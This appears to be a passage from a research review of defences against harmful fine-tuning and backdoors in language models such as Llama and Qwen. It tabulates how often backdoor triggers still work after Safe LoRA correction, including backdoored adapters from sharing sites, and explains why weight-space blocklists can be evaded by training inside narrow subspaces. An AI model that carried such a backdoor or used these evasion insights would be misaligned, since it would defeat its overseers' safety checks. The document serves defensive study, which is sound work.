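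In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that the size of an update is a poor guide to its harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Training on harmless film reviews without the penalty moved the weights more than twice as far. Shrinking a finished update can work because the optimiser is no longer running and can't adapt to the limit. During training, it can keep finding weights within the same distance that fit the harmful examples better.

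### Safe LoRA and hidden backdoors

The owner of a model may have no reason to suspect that it has a backdoor. Li and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to three published kinds of backdoor, projecting about half of the layers, those that deviated most from the alignment directions. In one kind, the trigger makes the model mislabel a film review or news story. In another, a trigger phrase makes it comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the correction, in models without safety training.

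| Effect of the trigger | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, film reviews | 100% → 100% | 100% → 51% | 100% → 100% |
| Wrong label, news | 100% → 0% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 99.8% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 100% → 100% | 74% → 62% | 62% → 36% |

The correction removed only one of the nine backdoors. On Qwen's news task, it left the backdoor intact and cut ordinary accuracy from 90% to 58%. The 1B model in the bottom row is a poor test, since it complied with 96% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Results for harmful requests were much the same with the chat versions of the two larger models. The trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 70% in Llama, and from 8% to zero in Qwen, where the backdoor had hardly worked before the correction.

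In the remaining kind, a user merges an ordinary adapter with a backdoored one from a sharing site. The Qwen chat model refused at least 98% of the test requests before the merge, but afterwards the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Safe LoRA lowered that rate by at most three percentage points. The Llama model refused almost none of these requests even before the merge, so its similar figures are not very informative.

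Safe LoRA may have failed against the wrong-label backdoor because the backdoor depends partly on weights that Safe LoRA does not correct, and because mislabelling a film review has no obvious connection with safety training. For the shared adapters, Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor sits in modules that safety training changed less, though they did not measure this. For a backdoor unrelated to refusal, a comparison with clean training on the task, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues used for image-describing models, seems a more natural choice than an allowlist of safety directions.

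### Harm in many unrelated subspaces

Every blocklist of harmful directions relies on there being few enough of them to list. Lu and colleagues tested this with single-entry allowlists. For each adapted weight matrix, they picked one input direction at random and let the update respond only to that direction. They trained on harmful data with eight different random choices, and the model learned to comply every time. It gave harmful answers to more than 65% of requests, about as many as after ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The eight updates were nearly orthogonal to one another, with cosines below 0.01.

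Because different weights can encode the same behaviour, a check on finished weights is weaker than control of the training that produces them.

However, controlling training helps only if the constraint covers the ways training could produce harm. When Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished updates onto a random quarter of the output directions, little harm remained. Training inside Lu and colleagues' far narrower subspaces still produced the full harm, because the updates could adapt to the restriction and grow as large as needed.

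The small cosines between the updates are less informative than the eight successes. If each update adds an output pattern whenever the input matches a given input pattern, the cosine between two updates is the cosine between their input patterns times the cosine between their output patterns. Random input patterns with 4,096 entries have a typical cosine of about 0.01, so the cosine between updates is tiny even if all eight add the same output pattern. A list that checks output patterns might therefore still catch them all.

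The result also doesn't rule out GuardSpace. A random input direction overlaps with the inputs that harmful prompts produce, and GuardSpace would remove that overlap. So the experiment is strong evidence against a short blocklist of harmful input directions, but it doesn't test one that covers every direction harmful prompts use.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a defence should hold the model's output fixed and leave the weights unconstrained. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, takes a few harmful requests and penalises any change in the vector from which the model picks the first word of its answer. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, an average of 5.7% of answers over four tasks were harmful, compared with 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the average task score was the same. On Llama, the share of harmful answers stayed below 9% when 30% of the data was harmful.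 In their own backdoor test, the method cut the share of harmful answers to triggered requests from 66% to 5%.

The choice of layer mattered as much here as it did for freezing. When the penalty was applied at layer 30 of 32 instead of at the end, 56% of answers were harmful, presumably because the last two layers could undo its effect. The method requires the provider to run the training, and the attackers in these tests did not adapt to it. The harmful training examples and the test requests also came from the same collection, so the method's low scores are evidence only about accidental contamination until someone tests it against deliberate evasion.
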